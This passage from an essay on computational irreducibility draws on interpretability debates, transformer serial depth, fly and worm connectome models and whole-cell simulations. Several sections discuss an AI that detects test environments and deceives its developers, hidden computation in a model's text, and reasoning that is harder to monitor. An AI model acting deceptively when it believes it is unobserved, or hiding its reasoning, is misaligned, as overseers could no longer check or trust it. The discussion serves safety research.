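Wolfram himself thinks that trained networks avoid much irreducibility. In an essay on ChatGPT, Wolfram (2023) described an "ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". Networks learn by exploiting regularities in their examples, and irreducibility limits the regularities they can find. The more fully a system uses its computing power, the more irreducible its behaviour is and the harder it is to train. Wolfram wrote that designers therefore tend to build networks in ways that restrict irreducibility. He took ChatGPT's success as a sign that writing an essay is "computationally shallower" than people had thought, and suggested that people normally use their brains for tasks that avoid irreducibility.

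Wolfram used "capability" to mean the power to carry out arbitrary computations, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence by competence at the tasks that people can do. This difference counts against the claim that general intelligence requires irreducibility, because a system could be generally intelligent with little irreducibility if most of those tasks are computationally shallow. But Wolfram also expected networks to need conventional software as a tool for serious mathematics and science. AI models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so either more of mathematics is shallow than he supposed or trained systems can do deeper computations than he expected.

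Wolfram later put more weight on the role of irreducibility in learning, connecting it with the core phenomena of machine learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). A summary from the Wolfram company describes learning as "sampling complexity" and suggests that this is why some of its successes are hard to explain. On this view, training selects whatever happens to work from the huge variety of things that simple programs can do, rather than constructing a tidy mechanism. The two essays are compatible, because a network could avoid long irreducible computations and still combine many small pieces that nobody can explain.

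### Agents and their environments

Even if researchers could read everything inside an AI system, its behaviour would also depend on the world around it. Peter Park made this the basis of an argument in 2022, in *The limited upside of interpretability*:

1. The best comparison for a large AI system is a biological one.
2. Ecosystems are often computationally irreducible. Nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the communities are complex, and they can produce entirely new conditions.
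3. The same three causes probably apply to an advanced AI and its environment.
4. The most efficient way to predict the AI's behaviour is therefore to run it in that exact environment, and data about its internals provide no shortcut.

Park accepted that coarse-grained models could make reliable predictions, but expected the predictions to be limited in scope. For example, an ecologist might predict the rough mix of species in a forest without being able to say which tree will fill a particular gap. Park therefore preferred simple safety plans, such as restricting what an AI can do and testing it in conditions like those of a high-security virus laboratory.

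Erik Jenner agreed that nobody could predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it, but replied that safety may depend on coarser facts. For example, anyone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even without being able to predict its moves. Jenner imagined a researcher finding that a chess network searched through possible continuations and gave high scores to winning positions. Before seeing the network make a move, the researcher could reasonably guess that it played well. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside an AI that checks whether it is still in a test environment. They could then change the result of that check and see whether the AI started to cheat people. Jenner called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

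Park conceded that a researcher might extract such facts quickly, but only with extreme luck, and he still preferred experiments. Jenner pointed out that deception makes experiments difficult. To find out whether an AI would turn on its developers if it had the chance, the developers would have to make it believe it had one.

Another commenter objected that people are not irreducible in Park's sense, since anyone who knows a person's goals, habits and knowledge can make many useful predictions about them. Park agreed completely and said his main point was that it is difficult to discover someone's intentions from access to their brain. That may well be true, but it is a claim about methods for reading minds and does not depend on irreducibility.

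A later reply criticised the concept itself, because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Sciences that use coarse models differ greatly in how well their predictions hold in new conditions, with chemistry doing well and ecology badly. Neural networks are as complicated as many ecosystems, but experiments on them are as repeatable as those in chemistry, so it is hard to say in advance whether interpretability will resemble chemistry or ecology.

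One commenter defended Park by arguing that Jenner's examples cover only dangers that people can already imagine and that are visible inside the machine. An AI might cause deaths through a long chain of effects in the outside world, and predicting those deaths would require simulating the world as well.

This defence is right about consequences, but the difficulty it describes does not come from intelligence. Nobody can forecast months ahead when a thermostat will switch on, because that depends on the weather. Yet one sentence describes its behaviour in every possible winter: it turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above. This does not guarantee that the pipes will never freeze, because that also depends on the boiler and the cold. Similarly, researchers who understood an AI's internals might be able to establish how it would respond to a situation, even if they could not foresee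 which situations would arise or what would follow.

### Step-by-step computation in transformers

How much irreducible computation could happen inside a current AI model? Most language models are *transformers*, networks that handle text as words or word fragments called *tokens*. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers to produce one new token, then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Wolfram counted about 400 core layers on the longest path through the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, which had 175 billion weights. There are no loops within a pass. The only loop runs through the text, so each iteration adds a visible token.

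In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) worked out how much sequential computation a neural network can do without showing it in readable form. They broke networks down into operations on one or two numbers and looked for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. The count restarts whenever the computation passes through something a person can read, such as a token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the hand-calculated upper bounds on this depth range from 4,490 for the one-billion-weight version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight version.

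Depth increases slowly as models grow. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling d would add only 400. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

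These numbers limit what a model can do in a single pass. If Rule 30 has no large shortcut even for parallel computers, a model of this depth could not compute the millionth row in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems also need more depth than a shallow network has. Predicting the next token can still take a lot of computation at low depth, because a pass performs billions of operations in parallel and there may be no way to get the same result with much less total work. But that amount of work is fixed for a text of a given length, while the work of predicting an irreducible process grows with the number of steps. In a standard transformer, only the loop through the text can continue indefinitely.

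Over a long output, that loop allows far more sequential computation. The model in the example above could perform a chain of up to 860 million operations while writing 100,000 tokens, and could record intermediate results in the text. According to Sheffield and colleagues, developers have increased their models' sequential computation by having them reason at greater length in text, while the depth of each pass has grown slowly. This is some evidence that difficult tasks need many steps, but it does not show that every step is necessary. Some researchers train models to do several written steps of reasoning in one pass, and where this works, the written reasoning took more sequential steps than the task needed.

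Developers cannot assume that visible reasoning is easy to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide computations in its text undetectably. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable even if training has garbled the text, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training begins.

Other designs allow much longer chains of computation that people cannot read. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of hidden steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text by revising many tokens at once over several rounds. Its depth is at most 23,571 if people can read what passes from one round to the next, and at most 608,016 if they cannot. The bound for the corresponding standard model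 is 21,235. These figures come from an automatic calculator and are probably too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own calculator gave results about 28% above those they worked out by hand.

OpenAI has moved slightly in this direction. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the Astra model uses recurrent depth, in which the same layers process the data more than once. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is still substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a possible cause, though the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the large gain in ability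 since GPT-4 (2023) required at most a doubling of the sequential computation in each pass.

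## Evidence from neuroscience

Human brains are the standard example of general intelligence, and Landgrebe and Smith rest much of their case on the claim that nobody can model one predictively. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to derive the behaviour of nervous systems from their parts, mostly in small animals. A successful simulation shows that the behaviour follows from the parts the modellers included, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict the behaviour without running the simulation. When a simulation fails, the modellers may simply have lacked data about the parts.

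### Fruit flies

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and of the synapses, the contact points through which they signal to one another. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage v and a recent input g, which follow two equations (with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts):

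20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g
5 dg/dt = −g

When v passes −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. A signal that arrives through n synapses raises g by 0.275n, or lowers it by that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. One signal can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time. Shiu and colleagues took every value from earlier work except 0.275, which they chose themselves.

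When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

They then tested the model on live flies, using light to switch on genetically altered neurons. Out of 106 types of neuron, the model predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though answering "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, it found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments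 confirmed this. Over all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding these 106 types.

Most of the errors have plausible explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the model misses effects caused by releasing a neuron from constant inhibition. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond.

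The model leaves out far more than that, since it reduces each cell to two numbers. Its success shows that a coarse-grained model can predict parts of a fly's behaviour. This counts against the idea that complex systems can't be modelled predictively, but the evidence comes from feeding and grooming responses, which are far from general intelligence.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the fly's motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. A connectome doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds, so the model had 734 unknown values. The researchers set them by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies. The median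 prediction was right about whether a neuron responds to light or to darkness for all 32 types where this was known. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors.

Neither the wiring nor the training was enough alone. With the correct wiring and random values, the models still predicted responses to light and darkness, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. Even the trained versions differed on one type of motion detector. In one group of versions it responded most strongly to upward motion, as it does in the fly, and in another to downward motion. The two groups had almost the same average error on the task, 5.297 and 5.316. A single measurement in a real fly is enough to tell which group is right, so the remaining uncertainty came from missing data and is not a sign of irreducibility.

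### Flies with simulated bodies

By 2026, several teams had connected such models to simulated bodies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons and keeps the values from Shiu and colleagues' model without further tuning. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached 18%. When they turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the leg commands from earlier runs, so that the commands no longer responded to what the fly sensed, it reached 2%. The behaviour depended on the fly's surroundings as well as its internal machinery, as Park argued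 about AI systems.

The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds, because the fly was steered by a rule the researchers wrote by hand. The rule compares the odour on the left with the odour on the right, and the connectome supplies only a number for how attractive the odour is. In one arena with three odour sources, the fly with scrambled wiring reached an average of 0.10 sources. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness at roughly its normal value, the same fly reached an average of 2.55.

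Tests without the body were more direct. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and 7 met criteria the team had written down in advance. One of the others failed because it depends on an electrical connection between two neurons, which the map does not record. Some of the rest worked only when the researchers added background activity.

The model's sense of smell needed correction. In a real fly, 5–10% of the neurons in a memory centre respond to an odour, but in the model 68% did. The researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to bring the figure into a realistic range. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different fly connectome, and corrects it by reversing the sign of one group of neurons and then multiplying the strength of another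 set of connections by eight. Both corrections relied on measurements from living flies, so neither model derived its odour responses from the wiring alone.

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Its simulated fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model control movement programs trained to imitate real flies. The company chose the links between brain and body by hand and warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

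Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such demonstrations can be. They attached the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically. They think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the added network. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is faithful to the brain.

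The values that a connectome leaves out can also reverse a scientific conclusion. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared one set of real connections with a shuffled version in a model of the fly's memory centre. The real wiring's memory score was 0.09 higher when each version was tuned separately, but 0.09 lower when only values consistent with measurements were allowed. The model could not learn at all with the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, so the fault lay in the model. Other findings held under every method of comparison, including that the real wiring is important for the fly's sense of direction.

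*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports a mathematical analysis of the fly's wiring that bears on Loosemore's premise that a mind's parts must interact in a tangled way. The analysis suggests that the fly's neural activity divides into small, largely independent groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Experiments on living flies have not yet established how far signals spread. If the analysis is right, scientists could study many of the fly's circuits separately.

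### The roundworm

If wiring were enough to predict neural activity, the roundworm *C. elegans* should have been the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap in the nerve cord, which later work addressed.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether the worm's wiring predicts how its neurons affect one another. They activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 showed a reliable response under a strict statistical test. The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the wiring. The simulation's predictions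 of response size had an R² below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strength and sign of each known connection to the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor.

Neural activity in worms differs from predictions based on their wiring partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. For example, a neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that were expected from the wiring to stay silent. Those responses weakened or disappeared in mutant worms that lack much of this chemical signalling, and the mutants' overall activity matched the wiring somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these chemicals.

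These results show that the wiring diagram was an incomplete list of parts, but they do not show that a complete list would fail to predict the worms' activity. The measured responses predicted patterns in the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, as one would expect if the earlier difficulty came from missing information.

Later models make more use of recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling. The model is driven by more than 100 other neurons and fitted to recordings of the whole brain, and it reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved,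 forty years after the wiring was first mapped.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union funded the Human Brain Project from 2013 to 2023 at a total cost of about €600 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years, and he planned to work up from detailed data on cells and synapses. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into brain atlases, databases and shared computing tools, and it ended without a working simulation of a human brain.

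*Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* concludes that large data projects of this kind have brought very limited progress in explaining thought. But the outcome is weak evidence about irreducibility, because the project never had the data for a fair test. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly 20 million times as many synapses as the fly connectome. Nobody has mapped them, and research on the worm shows that a map alone would not be enough.

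Extra detail can also make a simulation less useful. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), very detailed models are harder to fit to an individual or to interpret than simpler ones, because they rest on so many assumptions and take so much computing. A perfect simulation of a brain might therefore reproduce its behaviour without helping anyone explain it.

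### A test on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists cannot yet explain a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the field's standard methods could explain a device that engineers already understand completely. They applied the methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, as it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong*.

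"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. In one test, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. For nearly half of the transistors, this made no difference. For nearly half, it stopped all three games, and for a few hundred, it stopped only one or two. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* were "*Donkey Kong* transistors", although each transistor is a switch that the chip uses for very general operations. The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

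These methods failed even though the chip has an explanation, so neuroscientists' failure to explain the brain is weak evidence that no explanation exists. However, understanding the chip would not make everything it does predictable, since a programmer could use it to run Rule 30.

### The same rhythm from different parts

A small circuit in crabs and lobsters, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the stomach muscles. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire in a repeating sequence. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit with three model neurons, varying the neurons' properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2.2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real animals. Some of these circuits had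 very different synapse strengths and neuron properties but behaved almost identically.

Predicting the rhythm therefore doesn't require the exact value of every part. After watching a few cycles, an observer can use a simple shortcut at the level of the whole circuit, estimating when each group of neurons will fire next without knowing anything about the synapses.

Finding the right parts was much harder. Almost 98% of the combinations failed, and the researchers simulated every combination to find the ones that worked. Loosemore expected designers of minds to face this difficulty. But once the successful circuits are found, their behavior is easy to predict, so a system can be hard to design from its parts without being irreducible.

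### Linear models and learned predictors

Coarse descriptions also work for some recordings of the human brain. *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* (Nozari, Bertolero et al., 2023) compared several kinds of model on brain scans of 700 people and electrical recordings from inside the skulls of 122 patients, all at rest. Simple linear models predicted the signals at least as well as nonlinear ones and needed less computation.

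In its simplest form, a linear model says that

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + noise,

where x(t) lists the activity of each brain region at time t and A is a fixed table of numbers. The best forecast n steps ahead is Aⁿx(t), which repeated squaring finds without going through every step. But the forecast quickly loses its value. Suppose there is one region and A is 0.8. If its activity is 10 units above average now, the forecast is 8 units above average after one step and about 1 unit after ten. By then most of the actual variation comes from noise that the model cannot predict. The model has a shortcut, but there is little left to forecast.

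Nozari and colleagues gave four reasons why strongly nonlinear neurons might produce signals that look linear. Averaging over many neurons or over time is real coarse-graining, but measurement noise and short recordings could hide nonlinear behaviour that is still there. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, fitted nonlinear models to individual people's scans and found evidence that activity tends to settle towards distinct patterns, which a linear model with a single resting state cannot represent. Even if Nozari and colleagues are right, their result is weak evidence about the computations behind general intelligence, because people at rest are not solving hard problems.

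Other researchers predict the activity of individual neurons without deriving it from the wiring. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a large artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network could then predict how neurons would respond to images unlike those in the training videos, such as moving dots, and needed little extra data to adapt to a new mouse.

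*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 29,608 neurons in six mice, each shown tens of thousands of photographs. About half of the neurons responded reliably to repeated images, and networks with only two main layers predicted much of those neurons' activity. At least some of what the visual cortex does is therefore a shallow computation, though the brain might still carry out long irreducible computations elsewhere.

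### Criticality

Loosemore thought that intelligent systems must lie "on the edge of chaos". Some neuroscientists have a similar hypothesis, called *criticality*, that brains operate near the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows out of control.

In a simple model, each active neuron activates an average of m others. If m is below 1, one active neuron leads to an average total of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) activations. This total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. If m is above 1, activity can grow without limit. At the critical value of 1, bursts of activity called *avalanches* occur in a huge range of sizes. The probability of an avalanche of size s roughly follows a *power law*, falling as s^−1.5, so an avalanche 100 times larger is about 1,000 times less likely. Near the critical value, a small input can have effects on many scales, which might help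 a brain process information.

*May the 4C's be with you*, a review of brain-imaging research, lists reports of such avalanches in slices of rat brain, in awake monkeys and in human brain scans. Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew propose in a 2025 review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, that many biological processes keep the healthy brain near criticality. Slides on the National Academies website that cite this review make the stronger claim that the brain "must be near criticality to do most of its functions".

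Critics doubt the measurements. Hengen himself told WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". His team therefore relied on a stricter test. If the probability of an avalanche falls as s^−τ with its size and as T^−α with its duration, and average size grows as T^β, then a critical system should satisfy

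β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

In the simple model, τ is 1.5 and α is 2, so β should be 2, which matches its actual value. The team recorded the visual cortex of rats for nine days and found that the activity usually passed the test. After they blocked vision in one eye, the signs of criticality broke down, then returned within about two days.

In 2021, however, Alain Destexhe and Jonathan Touboul applied tests of this kind to two simulated systems that were not critical, and both passed. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, are sympathetic to the hypothesis but describe it as "continuously debated" and still ask what would count as definitive evidence. They also cite work showing that how researchers group and filter recordings can heavily distort the exponents.

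Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't support the necessity claim, because criticality and irreducibility are different properties. *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* argues that systems with very few variables can be critical. A simple example of one standard type it discusses is a single quantity x that changes according to dx/dt = −x³. It returns to zero slowly, following a power law, which is a mark of criticality. But if x starts at 1, its value at time t is 1/√(1 + 2t), so anyone can calculate its value at time 1,000,000 (about 0.0007) without simulating the time in between.

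Some evidence suggests that criticality matters for intelligence. *Critical Dynamics in the Association Cortex Predict Higher Intelligence* reports a link between children's intelligence and signs of criticality in their scalp recordings. But a link among human children can't show what a machine would need, because evolution was limited to living cells, which must avoid both silence and seizures, while engineers can use other materials and designs.

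## Evidence from systems biology

Biologists who study cells face a smaller version of the neuroscientists' problem. The simplest bacteria have about 500 genes, and biologists can list most of the molecules inside them. A cell isn't intelligent, so it can't show directly what a mind requires. But evolution produced both cells and brains, and Loosemore expected that the behavior of almost any system with many adapting, interdependent parts couldn't be derived from those parts. Cells are a fair test of that expectation.

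### A bacterium in 28 submodels

*Mycoplasma genitalium* is a parasite with 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) described a computer model of it that covers every gene whose function biologists had identified. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modeled each separately with whatever mathematics suited it. For metabolism, they calculated reaction rates at which the cell would make and use up each substance equally fast. They treated protein breakdown as a series of random events with a known average rate.

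The submodels share 16 variables, which record such things as the number of copies of each molecule and the shape of the cell. For every simulated second, the program does three things:

1. It divides the available molecules among the 28 processes.
2. It runs each submodel separately.
3. It combines the results and updates the shared variables.

This continues until the cell divides. The method assumes that the processes hardly affect one another within a second, although they do so a great deal over an hour. Karr and colleagues took more than 1,900 numerical values from over 900 publications, many of them about other species. The program's code is nearly 3,000 pages long, according to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*.

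To test the model, the team deleted each gene in turn and simulated the result. The model classed 284 genes as essential for growth and division and 117 as dispensable, and its classifications matched earlier laboratory experiments 79% of the time. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that 382 of this bacterium's 525 genes are essential, so calling every gene essential would be right about 73% of the time. The model's accuracy was only slightly higher, though the comparison is rough because the model classified only 401 genes.

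Some of the model's errors helped the team correct its enzyme speeds. The team measured the growth of 12 strains that each lacked one working gene, and the model's predictions were right for about two-thirds of them. In two of the cases it got wrong, a backup enzyme could do part of the missing gene's work, and the model's speed for that enzyme was too high. Only a narrow range of lower speeds fitted both the damaged strain and the normal one. Those speeds were close to measurements from closely related species, which the team had not used to set them.

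Karr and colleagues also found a regularity they had not programmed. The time a cell took to start copying its DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell, and the time it took to copy it varied by 39%, yet the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. The whole cycle varied less because a cell that starts late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster. As with the glider in the Game of Life, this was easy to explain once it had been seen, even though it was hard to predict from the rules.

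### The minimal cell

Later teams chose an even simpler organism. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a series of bacteria with as few genes as possible, and the one that modellers use, JCVI-syn3A, has 493. Even in these bacteria, the functions of some genes are unknown. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that when biologists published JCVI-syn3A's predecessor, they could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes, about 31% of the total.

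Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), built two versions of a model of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A. One treats the cell as evenly mixed and takes about four hours to simulate a cycle of up to two hours. The other tracks the position of every large molecule and took eight to ten hours to simulate the first 20 minutes. In the evenly mixed version, the cell's surface doubled in an average of 97 minutes, while real cells divide about every 105 minutes. But 33 of the 207 simulated cells stalled because they ran out of a substance they needed to take in sugar. Restoring one gene that the bacterium's designers had removed fixed the problem in the model, and biologists could test this prediction on living cells.

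In March 2026 the same laboratory published a three-dimensional simulation of the complete cell cycle, including division. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, report that it reproduces the cell's doubling time, its number of ribosomes (the molecular machines that make proteins) and how long its RNA messages last. It also matches the measured ratio between copies of the chromosome region where copying starts and copies of the region where it ends, which the 2022 model underestimated. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that, on average, the length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one.

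The team did not derive all this from the parts alone. Their adjustments and borrowings included the following:

- In 2022 they took most reaction speeds from related organisms, and scaled most of the starting amounts of small molecules from measurements on *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium.
- They raised the number of copies of one sugar-processing enzyme from the measured 227 to 775, because the lower figure fitted badly with the known chemistry.
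- They also changed the counts of two enzymes that make the cell's membrane, to match other species.
- In the 2026 model, images of real cells constrain the growth of the simulated one.
- An artificial force pushes the two copies of the chromosome apart, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, because nobody knows how this bacterium separates them.

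Yates adds that the team repeatedly checked the simulation against experiments and refined it. The two-minute agreement is therefore weak evidence on its own. The model's fit to so many different measurements at once is stronger evidence, because a change that improves the fit to one can easily worsen the fit to another.

These models count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system predictively, because their definition of a complex system covers every organism. The models predict averages, not the history of any one cell, and a bacterium in a laboratory dish has an unusually steady environment. Landgrebe and Smith might raise both points in reply, but their claim makes no exception for simple organisms or for averages.

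### What the simulations cost

As with the fly models, a successful simulation is not a shortcut. Weak emergence allows for successful simulation, so one would expect these results whether or not cells are irreducible.

The running times don't settle the matter either, because they depend on the hardware and the level of detail, and a slow program doesn't prove that a fast one can't exist. The *M. genitalium* model needed ten hours to simulate one division, about as long as the real cell takes. The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the three-dimensional model took four to six days on two graphics processors for each cycle, or 55 to 82 times as long as the cell takes. The 50 simulations used 15,000 processor-hours. The evenly mixed model of 2022 needed far less computation because it left out the molecules'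 positions, but this made it less accurate. Its RNA messages lasted an average of 3.4 minutes, compared with 2 minutes in the spatial version.

A simulation can also be hard to understand even when it works. In *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output*, Landon, Chalkley and colleagues (2021) had all of the *M. genitalium* model's code but found its output so hard to interpret that they trained neural networks to help. They trained one network for each of 267 chemical reactions, to label the reaction as normal or abnormal after a gene deletion.

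Cells do have shortcuts for some coarse quantities. Biologists have long related a bacterium's growth rate to its ribosome content, as *An expanded whole-cell model of E. coli* describes. In the simplest version, ribosomes make up a fraction φ of the cell's protein, and a ribosome takes a time τ to make its own weight in protein. The total protein M then grows at the rate

dM/dt = (φ/τ)M,

so it doubles every τ ln 2/φ. If τ is 7.5 minutes and φ is 0.2, the doubling time is 26 minutes, and a biologist can calculate the mass of a colony ten hours ahead without following a single molecule. The formula assumes that all the ribosomes keep working and that food doesn't run out. Somebody also has to measure φ, which depends on how the cell regulates its genes.

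### The feed-forward loop

Biologists can sometimes derive the behaviour of a small part of a cell without simulating it. Many genes carry instructions for proteins that switch other genes on or off, and these links form a network. In the early 2000s the biologist Uri Alon and his colleagues looked for *network motifs*, small patterns of links that occur much more often in a real network than in randomly rewired versions of it. One of them, the *feed-forward loop*, appeared 40 times in their map of *E. coli*'s network, compared with an average of about 7 times in the random versions.

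The loop has three members. A signal from outside activates protein X. X switches on the gene for protein Y, and the gene for protein Z switches on only if X is active and the amount of Y has passed a threshold K. Suppose the signal arrives when there is no Y in the cell. The cell makes Y at a rate β and loses a fraction α of it per minute, so

dY/dt = β − αY, which gives Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^−αt).

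Y therefore reaches the threshold after a delay of

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − αK/β)].

If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes and the threshold is half of Y's final level, then T is 30 minutes. A 20-minute signal brings Y to only 37% of its final level, so the cell makes no Z. During a 40-minute signal, the cell makes Z for the last 10 minutes. When the signal stops, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops at once. The loop therefore filters out brief signals without delaying the response to the end of a long one. Alon's group measured this behaviour in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, with a delay of about 20 minutes after the signal came on and none after it went off.

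The result is an invariant in the sense used earlier. If there is no Y at the start and nothing else produces Y or Z, the cell will not make Z until the signal has been present for a total of at least T, however complicated the rest of the cell is. The starting condition matters because two 20-minute signals five minutes apart would switch on Z, since some Y is left over from the first. The wiring diagram also doesn't determine what the loop does. If either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, the same three links filter out brief interruptions of a signal instead of brief signals. As with the fly and worm connectomes, someone has to measure how the parts combine.

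### How selection can produce modules

A small circuit is worth analysing separately only if the rest of the system has little effect on it. Biologists call such a circuit a *module*, a group of components with many strong links to one another and few to anything else. Karr and colleagues relied on modules when they divided their model of a bacterium into 28 processes. Engineers use modules deliberately, but evolution does not select cells for being easy to understand.

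In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed a reason why it might do so anyway. They evolved simulated electronic circuits by copying them with random changes and keeping the copies that came closest to a target. One target was

(A XOR B) AND (C XOR D),

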